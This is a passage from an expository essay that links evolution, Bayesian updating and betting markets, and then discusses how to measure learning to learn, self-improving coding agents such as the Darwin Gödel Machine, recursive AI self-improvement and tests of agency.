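| Starting shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Share of the population | Probability | Share of the money |
| What favours each alternative | Fitness: 1, 2, 4 | Likelihood: 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | Belief: 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 |
| What we divide by | Mean fitness: 1.9 | Probability of the evidence: 0.38 | Price: 0.38 |
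| New shares | 0.26, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.26, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.26, 0.32, 0.42 |

If the bettors now bet on another event of the same kind, the price will be about 52 cents. The market's estimate has risen from 38% to 52%, although no bettor has changed her mind. The market is the learner here, and it stores what it has learned in the distribution of wealth among the bettors.

Such a market also learns well. Beygelzimer and colleagues score each prediction by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a 50% prediction always has a loss of 0.69. They prove that the market's total loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the share of the money that bettor started with. If 100 bettors start with equal amounts of money, the limit is ln 100, or about 4.6, however many bets they make.

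The proof assumes that everyone bets by the Kelly rule and that no one considers their own effect on the price. Many real bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount because they find the full amount too risky. When Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors who staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed volatile, as if recent results had too much influence on it.

Real traders can depart much further from the Kelly rule. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, describe how a trader who knows that a price is too high may buy anyway, hoping to sell before it falls. A trader who bets against the price may run out of money before it corrects. Wealth can then go to people who are good at predicting other traders rather than events. Simulations by Beygelzimer and colleagues partly address this problem. When only some bettors followed the Kelly rule, wealth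 still moved among those bettors as Bayes' rule predicts. But everyone's money affects the price, so this doesn't guarantee that the market as a whole learns well.

### New types, and fitness that depends on others

Selection can only change the shares of types that already exist. If no organism has a fitness of 8, selection cannot produce one, just as a Bayesian learner can never come to believe a hypothesis it gave zero probability. New types come from mutation, which the replicator equation leaves out.

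Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, argues that the analogy with Bayesian learning does not hold for real evolution. However, Akyıldız showed in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) that selection with mutation matches a different kind of Bayesian learner, which tracks something that may change between observations. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) describes the same alternation between mutation and updating.

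Suppose 10% of each type's offspring mutate, half into each of the other two types. After selection and mutation, the shares are about 0.27, 0.32 and 0.41. We get the same numbers for the bent coins if, after each toss, your friend has a 10% chance of secretly swapping her coin for one of the other two at random.

The match is exact, but it has the odd implication that a population in a constant environment is like a learner who wrongly suspects that someone keeps swapping the coin. This is because the swaps happen in the world the learner is tracking, whereas organisms mutate even if their surroundings never change. The model also lists every possible type in advance, so it doesn't explain where a truly new type comes from.

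Iacovacci prefers to compare evolution to a series of experiments, in which each mutant offspring is like a treated patient and its parent is like the control. If the parent's type leaves 2 offspring on average and the mutant's leaves 2.2, the mutation has an effect of 0.2. This comparison separates the effects of selection and mutation. In the population of three types, selection alone raises mean fitness from 1.9 to 2.58, and mutation then reduces it to 2.54, because the fittest type can only mutate into a less fit type.

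This is a useful way to account for mutation, although Iacovacci develops it only for asexual organisms in a constant environment. He objects to the Bayesian analogy partly because many systems have the form of the replicator equation without doing any inference. His own analogy is open to the same objection, because a population of bacteria has no researcher to compare the two groups and draw a conclusion, as a medical trial does.

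The match with Bayes' rule also fails when a type's fitness depends on what the others are doing. A bird that steals food may do very well in a flock that mostly searches for it, but will go hungry if the others steal too. The evidence for a hypothesis doesn't weaken when more people believe it. Harper therefore regards Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator equation, in which a type's fitness doesn't depend on the rest of the population.

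Such a flock is more like a group of players adjusting to one another than one learner discovering a fact, and there may be no settled answer for it to reach. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) cites work by Börgers and Sarin and by Sato and Crutchfield, who showed that the same equations can describe several agents learning by trial and error.

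### Sexual reproduction as an algorithm

Another proposed match is between sexual reproduction and multiplicative weights, a method that computer scientists use for choosing repeatedly among several options. The learner gives each option a weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by 1 + ε × payoff, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. *Making the most of potential* shows that this method becomes the replicator equation as ε grows without limit. With a small ε, the weights change less. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the payoffs are 1, 2 and 4, the new weights are 0.46, 0.30 and 0.24 when ε = 0.1, but 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42 under the replicator equation.

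In *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012) modelled evolution as a game between genes, in a species whose offspring take each gene at random from one of two parents. Each gene's variants, or alleles, are its possible moves, and an allele's share of the population is the probability that the gene makes that move. All the genes receive the same payoff, which depends on the fitness of the organism they produce together. Chastain and colleagues proved that if fitnesses differ only slightly, allele shares change as if each gene were using the multiplicative weights algorithm.

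An allele's payoff depends on its average fitness across all its partners. In an example from *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015), one allele has a fitness of 1.5 with a partner found in 40% of the population and 1.2 with a partner found in the other 60%. Its average fitness is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.32. This is higher than the population's mean fitness of 1.005, so the allele's share rises from 25% to 33%. Sex therefore favours alleles that work well with many partners, whereas asexual reproduction favours the best single combination.

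The proof assumes that the alleles of different genes occur independently. Meir and Parkes point out that selection breaks this assumption. In their example, 9.4% of the next generation has a particular pair of alleles, while independence would imply 8.8%. Chastain and colleagues could reply that they rely on a theorem by Thomas Nagylaki, according to which such departures soon become small when fitnesses are nearly equal. But this objection no longer matters much for the equation, because Meir and Parkes proved a version of the match that needs neither independence nor nearly equal fitnesses.

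The interpretation has held up less well. In a 2014 paper, Chastain and colleagues claimed that sexual evolution maximises a mixture of performance and diversity, which might help explain why sex is so common. Meir and Parkes found that this follows from the population settling down, wherever it settles, so it isn't a special advantage of sex. *Game changing mutation* adds that Chastain and colleagues did not show that fitness steadily increases.

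### Evolution and neural networks

In 2016 the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argued that evolution can learn in the same way as neural networks. In their argument, the links through which genes switch one another on and off correspond to the weights in a network.

In a simple kind of neural network, units that are active together develop stronger links. This is known as Hebb's rule, and one version of it is

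change in weight = learning rate × activity of one unit × activity of the other

Here a unit's activity is +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. The link between two units strengthens if they are in the same state and weakens if they differ. Selection can have a similar effect on links between genes. Suppose organisms do best when genes A and B are both on. A mutation that makes A help switch on B will make this combination more reliable, so the mutation will tend to spread.

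The main evidence comes from simulations. In 2014 Watson and colleagues evolved model gene networks under selection for several patterns of gene activity. The evolved networks could later reproduce those patterns, even from incomplete or damaged starting points, as some neural networks do with stored memories. They could also combine features of those patterns in new ways, which is relevant to whether populations can become better at evolving.

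Iacovacci treats this work as an extension of the Bayesian analogy, but his objection about mutation is weaker here because mutations supply the changes to the links. The match still depends on the right mutations being available. A neural network can also adjust a link after a single example, while a population has to wait for a suitable mutant to arise and leave offspring. The simulations show that evolution can learn in this way under favourable conditions, but they don't show how often real populations do.

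### Frank's common form

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts natural selection, Bayesian updating and most methods of training neural networks into one form:

Δθ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ

θ is whatever changes, such as the average of a trait in a population or a weight in a network, and Δθ is the size of the change. The force *f* is how steeply performance rises with θ. The metric *M* determines how far a given force moves θ. The bias *b* covers other systematic changes, such as the momentum that some training methods carry over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

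Suppose the three types of organism have spines 1, 2 and 3 millimetres long. When their shares change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, the average length rises from 1.70 to 2.16 millimetres. In Frank's terms, *M* is the variance in spine length, which is 0.61, and *f* is the slope of relative fitness against length, which is about 0.75. Multiplying *M* by *f* gives the rise of 0.46 millimetres. In gradient descent, the basic method of training a neural network, the learning rate takes the place of the variance. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a slope of 5, a weight in the network moves by 0.05.

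One difference is that an engineer chooses the learning rate, whereas a population can use up its variance. Once every organism has a 3-millimetre spine, *M* is zero, and selection can't lengthen the spines further until mutation supplies new variation.

Frank derives his law from the Price equation, which divides any change in an average into the part due to changing shares and the part due to changing values. He says the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. No experiment could refute it, so we learn very little about a system from the fact that it fits the law. The law is more useful for translating ideas between fields. For example, a biologist who learns that momentum often speeds up the training of neural networks can ask what, if anything, plays the same part in a population.

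### What a shared equation leaves open

Radioactive decay can also produce the same shares without any learning. Suppose a lump of metal contains three radioactive isotopes in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 20%, 40% and 80% of their atoms, respectively, survive the next hour. The shares among the surviving atoms will be 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. Shalizi claimed only that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, not that everything that follows the equation is a Bayesian learner.

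Harper would probably reply that a population gains information about its environment. This does distinguish populations from isotopes, since different types spread in cold and hot places, while isotopes decay at the same rate in both. Evolution can therefore count as learning by a species under De Houwer's definition, because the environment caused the change. The equation alone can't establish that cause.

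A system can also learn without rewards or selection acting on a population. *Spontaneous and Collective Learning in a Minimal Agent-Environment Model* (Ariosto, Garnier-Brun and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple program that has neither. The program sorts data into two groups and then trains on its own labels, with a penalty for large weights. Under some conditions, its labels come to follow the real division in the data.

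Two systems that share an equation may not share a goal. A Kelly bettor wants to get richer, but a type of organism has no goal of increasing its share of the population. Bhui and colleagues point out that a population may not even behave as if it were maximising any single quantity. In the flock of birds, thieves can spread while the flock finds less food in total.

Selection also lacks foresight. A type that leaves four offspring this summer will spread even if all four will die in the winter. A forecaster who uses Bayes' rule can include the coming winter among her hypotheses before she has lived through one.

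Even a perfect Bayesian learner may predict a source well without learning the rule it follows. In an example from Shalizi's paper, a source produces a string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in runs of even length. The learner can consider only hypotheses that allow every possible sequence. With enough data, its predictions become practically as good as those of someone who knows the rule, but it always assigns some probability to a single 1 between two 0s, which the rule forbids. An investigator who scored only its predictions would wrongly conclude that it had learned the rule.

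## Measuring learning to learn and self-improvement

A chess program that trains overnight plays better in the morning, but it may need just as many games as before to learn draughts. Getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning, and people often confuse both with two further achievements. A system can alter the means by which it learns, and it can help to build a better system to replace it. Each of the four needs its own measurement:

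| What improves | How to show it |
|---|---|
| Performance on one task | Test the same task before and after practice |
| Learning of new tasks (learning to learn) | Give a series of new tasks of equal difficulty, and see whether the later ones take less practice |
| The system's own means of learning | Give the original and the altered system the same new tasks and the same resources, and compare their progress |
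| The next system | Compare a successor built with the system's help with one built without it, at the same cost |

### Harlow's learning sets

In 1949, Harry Harlow reported an experiment that offered a simple way to separate learning from learning to learn. Eight monkeys worked through 344 problems. In each problem, a monkey chose between two objects, one of which had food under it. The food stayed with the same object while the objects changed sides unpredictably. After a number of trials, Harlow brought out two new objects and the monkey had to start again. The monkeys got faster with each new problem.

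The second-trial score is the most useful. On the first trial, the monkey can't know which object hides the food. As Medin (1972) points out, that trial only provides information, so scores on it can't improve from problem to problem. On the second trial, a monkey that understands the task can be right every time by choosing the same object if it had food and the other one if it didn't. Harlow's monkeys did little better than chance on the second trial of the early problems, but by the end of the series they were right well over 90% of the time.

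Scores on later trials mix the two kinds of learning. Suppose a monkey starts every problem at 50% correct, and each trial removes 13% of its remaining errors. It will be right 56.5% of the time on the second trial and about 75% on the sixth. If it learns nothing about such problems in general, its scores will be the same on problem 300 as on problem 1. A rise in second-trial scores from one problem to the next can't come from longer practice with the objects, because the monkey has seen them only once.

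The monkeys could also have improved from one problem to the next without learning a strategy, because after thousands of trials they were presumably calmer and less distracted. Harlow, Harlow and colleagues (1960), in *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response*, compared groups of infant monkeys between 60 and 360 days old. They found that the ability to learn a first problem stopped improving at about 150 days, while the ability to form learning sets was below the adult level in every group and almost absent in the youngest. The youngest monkeys must also have got used to the apparatus, yet they hardly improved from one problem to the next.

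The strategy the adult monkeys learned worked for any pair of objects, but only if the food stayed with one of them. It would fail every time in a game where the food switched objects after every trial. An investigator therefore has to ask how widely learning to learn transfers, just as with ordinary learning.

### Bacteria that got better at evolving

A population can also get better at adapting, which biologists call an increase in evolvability. If evolution counts as learning by a species, this is a change in how the species learns. Barnett, Meister and Rainey tried to produce such a change in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* (*Experimental evolution of evolvability*, *Science*, 2025).

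One form of the bacterium makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of its liquid, and the other makes no cellulose. For three years, the biologists required lineages to evolve back and forth between the two forms. A lineage had six days to lose the mat and three to regain it. Each round began with a single colony, so the next change had to come from a fresh mutation. If a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, it went extinct, and a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place. Selection within a round therefore favoured cells that grew well in the current conditions, while selection across rounds favoured lineages whose descendants could change again.

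One of the four sets of eight lineages went through 80 changes of form, and its lineages came to rely mainly on a gene that helps keep cellulose production off. A seven-letter stretch of DNA near the beginning of this gene sometimes duplicates by accident. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so the seven extra letters garble everything after them, the gene stops working, and the mat forms. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene. Gaining two more copies also repairs it, because 21 extra letters is a multiple of three.

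Repeated stretches of DNA are especially prone to such mutations, so each extra copy made the next change more likely. With five extra copies, the gene mutated this way about 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor. As lineages began to switch in this way, the extinction rate per change of form fell from 26% to 10%.

Earlier mutations had repeatedly weakened the gene, and others had compensated by increasing its transcription, eventually to 30 times the original level. The increased transcription also made accidental duplication more common. This process required no foresight, since each mutation spread because it helped immediately.

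In a harsher follow-up test, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages with one extra copy each, cut the population size 30-fold and allowed only a day for each change. Every lineage that made the first change by losing its extra copy failed at the second. The survivors descended from lineages that had gained copies, and ended with eight extra copies on average.

The switch evolved in only one of the four original sets. One set died out, and in the other two a DNA-repair gene broke, which raised the mutation rate at least 300-fold across the whole genome. The bacteria with the switch got better only at moving between two forms they had reached many times before, so their improvement is more like the faster relearning in *Stentor* than the monkeys' success with new objects.

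In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) found a similar division among self-replicating computer programs. Some populations evolved so that mutations tended to produce what had worked before, which helped them readapt quickly to familiar environments. Higher mutation rates helped populations adapt to entirely new environments. An experimenter who tested only familiar environments would therefore miss the second kind of evolvability.

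Some evidence suggests that the bacterial switch had wider benefits. When the repeats caused the change that removed the mat, another mutation accompanied it 21% of the time, compared with 6% when the change had another cause. Tests showed that some of these extra mutations were useful. Barnett and colleagues think that lineages that switched early had more time to adapt in other ways.

*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* says the experiment was the first to show in real time that selection can favour features that make a lineage more adaptable. This seems too generous, since Barnett and colleagues themselves cite earlier experiments in which selection favoured microbes with higher overall mutation rates. Their contribution was to show mutation becoming biased towards useful changes. They acknowledge that the conditions were contrived, although bacteria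 that must keep evading an immune system may face similar conditions.

### A program that edits its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for a realistic AI agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system works as follows:

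1. It begins with an archive containing one coding agent, which is a language model with a simple harness for running commands and editing files.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance.
3. The parent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it. The more promising agents get more tasks.
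5. The new agent joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent, and the process starts again.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing Python software, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score on the full set of tasks rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and a routine for making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

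The Darwin Gödel Machine learned only by changing its harness. The weights of its underlying language model stayed fixed, as did the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. The system therefore altered part of its own means of improvement, while people had designed the rest.

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent made every edit, even after better agents had been produced. Scores rose early but soon levelled off. The other had no archive, so each new agent had to build on the most recent working one, and a single bad edit could hold back all later agents. The full system outscored both controls on both tests.

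The control with a fixed editor is the best evidence of self-improvement, because it suggests that later agents were better than the first at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues also argue that since editing one's own code is a programming task, an agent that scores higher on programming tests should be better at editing itself. That is plausible, but a direct test would be to give the first and last agents the same program to improve, with the same number of attempts.

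Some of the reported gain comes from how the agents were selected. A system that picks the best of many agents by their test scores tends to pick ones that were lucky on that test. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the score rose 24 points, from 14% to 38%. On the full set it rose 16.5 points, nearly a third less. The 50% score on SWE-bench also comes from tasks used during the run, so it may be too high for the same reason.

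The agents also did better on tests that were not used to select them. The one developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the one developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent improved much less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%. The improved harness also worked with other language models, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%.

Extra computation may explain another part of the gain. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving any task, makes three independent attempts and always recognises a correct answer, it will solve 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the tasks. Real agents gain less from repetition, because they fail some tasks on every attempt and may choose the wrong answer. Still, an agent that has learned to try three times uses more computation per task, so a fair comparison would give the original agent the same amount.

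Later systems have extended the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. An agent that scores 30% but whose descendants average 45% may be a better parent than one that scores 40% but whose descendants average 35%. Barnett and colleagues selected their bacteria on the same principle, since a lineage survived only if its descendants could make the next change. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and it has made gains in several domains. Showing that a system improves faster when more of it is editable still requires a comparison with the original procedure, using the same resources.

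### When gains compound

Self-improvement can run out quickly even if every round succeeds. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before:

| *r* | First four gains | Total after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | 260 |

When *r* is below 1, the total approaches 10 / (1 − *r*) as the rounds continue but never exceeds it. For *r* = 0.5, this limit is 20. Progress is steady when *r* is 1 and accelerates when *r* is above 1.

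To estimate *r*, an investigator needs a scale with no ceiling, because gains shrink near the top of a test even if the agent is getting better at improving itself. Each round also needs the same resources. If a company doubles its computing power every round, its gains may grow without any help from its AI.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models what determines whether gains grow. In outline, his reproduction number is

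*R* = (boost to research × share of the boost that gets through) / growth in difficulty

Suppose each extra unit of AI capability could make research 12% more productive, but half of that gain is lost in reviewing, testing and building the next system. Suppose each unit also makes further progress 8% harder. Then *R* is 0.5 × 12 / 8 = 0.75, and the effects of an improvement fade. If better review preserved 80% of the gain, *R* would be 1.2 and the effects would grow.

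In the simplest version of the model, adding computing power or researchers speeds up progress without changing *R*, because improvements and difficulties both arrive sooner. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that improvements are compounding, and compounding may begin before it shows in the pace of progress. The length of a development cycle also limits the speed, because an improvement's effect can grow by at most a factor of *R* per cycle, however fast research becomes.

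Burtsev also shows that improvements can compound across organisations even when they would fade within each one. If two companies each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances, the pair has an *R* of 1.1. A company that measured only the effect of its own work would conclude that progress was not compounding.

### Is AI research compounding?

People often call this process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term covers. According to *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, some people use it for any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model. Others use it only if the feedback makes growth faster than exponential, or only if AI does the whole job alone.

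Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask whether AI could accelerate its own progress with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

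- how fast AI algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, which they put at 1 because estimates suggest that both have tripled each year;
- how much one extra point on the index adds to research effort, which nobody has measured properly;
- how strongly better algorithms raise the index, which they put at 6.5.

The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. To estimate it, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start, and used a survey in which Anthropic engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, this comes to 9% per point. The three numbers multiply to about 0.6, so the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

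This result depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year. If that is right and research effort is still tripling, the first number would rise from 1 to 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But research effort has probably been growing faster than that recently, which raises the threshold again. They also think the engineers exaggerated their gains.

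Anthropic has since made a more modest estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. A doubling over the same 16 points would be only 4.4% per point. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

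However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If all of the doubling in research speed had come in the last four points, the return over those points would have been 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. Two of them, who work at METR and wrote its note on the paper, call the calculation a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

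Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so an independent check would be valuable. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and the percentage doesn't measure how much they contribute by setting goals, catching mistakes and deciding which results to use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces the change from people copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to agents writing and editing whole files. A system that could build its successor unaided would be a further step.

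The share of work that AI does is also a poor guide to how fast the whole project goes. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose coding once took 40% of a project's time and is now eight times as fast. The project takes 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 of the original time, so it is only about one and a half times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.7 times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

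Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of AI cost almost nothing in February 2026 and about $600 by late August. He guesses that a steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If researchers produced more in August than in February, part of the reason may be that they were using far more computing power. To separate the effect of a better model from that of more computing power, a company could randomly assign teams a newer or older model, with the same budget and deadline.

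Research tasks with a measurable result provide a more direct test. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes how METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions. By METR's very uncertain estimate, a person needs about 16 hours to achieve a further 1% speedup, with much of that time spent on ideas that fail.

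*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot picking apples, which may take the low-hanging fruit and leave the rest. An agent that starts with a neglected program can make large gains from easy improvements, but those gains are little evidence of whether it could keep improving the program. Most of the easy improvements to the speedrun had already been made, so it was a harder test.

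Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI may improve quickly at jobs like this, where a computer can check the result, but much less at others. A system could then speed up its own development without a comparable gain in breadth, which intelligence requires. To detect this, an investigator would have to test each new version on unfamiliar problems outside AI research, including some that are hard to score automatically.

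## Measuring agency

Barnett and colleagues studied bacteria that got better at switching between two forms without trying to, whereas a coding agent that rewrites its own tools seems to be trying to pass its tests. The apparent difference is agency, but researchers disagree about what counts as evidence that a system is pursuing a goal.

A thermostat switches a heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. If the concentration of certain chemicals has been rising over the past few seconds, the bacterium swims for longer before tumbling, so over many runs it drifts towards food. A coding agent reads a bug report, edits a program, runs the tests and keeps editing until they pass.

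Evidence that any of the three is an agent has to show that describing it in terms of goals captures something that a description of its parts leaves out. That evidence won't come from finding a part that physics can't describe, because all three are physical mechanisms.

### Three accounts of agency

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives examples of where this helps and where it doesn't. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. But one of the neural networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers,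 so "it wants to win" is a much shorter description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its goal and its switching rule are about equally simple.

One objection is that the usefulness of treating a system as an agent depends on who is predicting its behaviour. Dennett replied that the patterns in an agent's behaviour are real even if a predictor doesn't need them. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers without supposing that she wanted anything. They would still miss that she could have placed the same order in many other ways, with the same effect on the market.

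Another tradition focuses on how the system is organised. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained purposeful behaviour in terms of feedback. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful because signals from the ship correct its course. An investigator can check this by blocking the signals. A thermostat also counts as purposeful by this criterion, which many people therefore consider too broad.

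In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed stricter conditions. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity according to norms. On this organisational account, the norms come from the system's need to keep itself in existence. A bacterium must find food to survive, whereas a thermostat's existence does not depend on keeping the room warm. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) make a similar distinction. They call current AI agents "agentic", meaning they give the impression of agency, and reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which so far arguably include only living organisms.

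The best argument for this account is that it explains whose goal a system pursues. It attributes the thermostat's target temperature to the householder and the need for food to the bacterium itself. However, a honeybee that dies stinging an intruder seems to act for a goal without preserving itself, and a coding agent could pursue a harmful goal very competently with no stake in its own survival. The account seems more useful for identifying living things than for predicting what a system will do.

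Michael Levin treats agency as a matter of degree, and judges it by which interventions change a system's behaviour. To change what a mechanical clock does, we have to alter its parts. We can change a thermostat's target without rewiring it, a dog responds to training, and a person may respond to a reason. The more agency a system has, the less we need to know about its internal workings to control it. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane et al., 2026), which Levin co-wrote, describes a research field that uses experiments to find out which systems such methods work on, instead of deciding in advance which systems should be described as having minds.

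This is practical advice for an engineer, but what works also depends on what the investigator can communicate. We can give a language model written reasons because people trained it on text, but we can't reason with an octopus, even though it may have more goals of its own.

The accounts give different verdicts on the three systems:

| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
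| Intentional stance | Borderline: its rule is as simple as its goal | Some use: "seeks food" predicts the drift but not each turn | Very useful |
| Feedback | Purposeful | Purposeful | Purposeful when test results guide its edits |
| Self-maintenance | Not an agent | An agent | Not an agent |
| Intervention that works | Changing the target | Changing the chemicals around it | Giving instructions or reasons |

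### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation:

1. List some goals the system might have, and work out which actions would best serve each one.
2. Build an agent model that usually takes the best action for one of these goals but sometimes makes mistakes.
3. Build a device model that responds to its immediate circumstances by fixed rules, also with some mistakes.
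4. Calculate how probable each model makes the observed behaviour.
5. Start with even odds and update them with Bayes' rule.

Suppose an experimenter moves food at random between the two arms of a maze, and an animal finds it in nine of ten trials. Before the experiment, she wrote down a goal model in which the animal wants the food and reaches it 90% of the time. This model gives the exact sequence of nine successes and one failure a probability of

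0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039

If the animal turned at random, the probability would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The probability under the goal model is about 40 times higher, so if she began with even odds between the two models, the goal model now has a probability of about 97.5%.

She had to choose 90% beforehand, since otherwise she could pick whatever figure fitted best. Orseau and colleagues avoid the choice by averaging over all possible error rates. This gives the sequence a probability of 1/110, only about nine times its probability by chance.

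Either way, the comparison rules out only chance. A device that turns towards the stronger smell nine times in ten also gives the sequence a probability of 0.039. More trials of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two models, because they make identical predictions.

To separate them, the experimenter could seal the food so that it has no smell, and always put the smell in the opposite arm. At first even an animal that wants the food should follow the smell, since it has been a reliable guide. After enough practice, the predictions differ:

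| Model | Finds the food when the smell is with it | Finds the food after practice with the smell opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Wants food and can learn where it is | 90% | 90% |
| Follows smell by a fixed rule | 90% | 10% |
| Turns at random | 50% | 50% |

If the animal then found the food in nine of ten trials, the goal model would beat the fixed rule by about 43 million to one.

A more flexible device could still pass. It might strengthen whatever turn had led to food, as Thorndike thought his cats did, without representing food as a goal. To test whether an animal represents an outcome as a goal, psychologists change the outcome's value. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported training rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then making some of them ill after they ate the pellets elsewhere. When these rats could press the lever again, now without receiving pellets, they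 pressed it less, although pressing had never made them ill. They seemed to take into account what the lever had produced. Adams later found that much longer training could make rats keep pressing even after the pellets had been paired with illness, so the same action can start out goal-directed and become a habit.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the method favoured the agent model by about 940 to 1. It also favoured the agent model when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. The method classified circling and following walls as device behaviour.

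The results depend on the models the investigator includes. The only goals on the list were the four balloons, so the agent model could not describe a triangle whose goal was to stay near walls. The method also classifies behaviour only as that of an agent or a device, even when neither description is any good. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, but a model of pure chance would have predicted its moves better than either model. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested only small grids, and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

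### Changing what actions do

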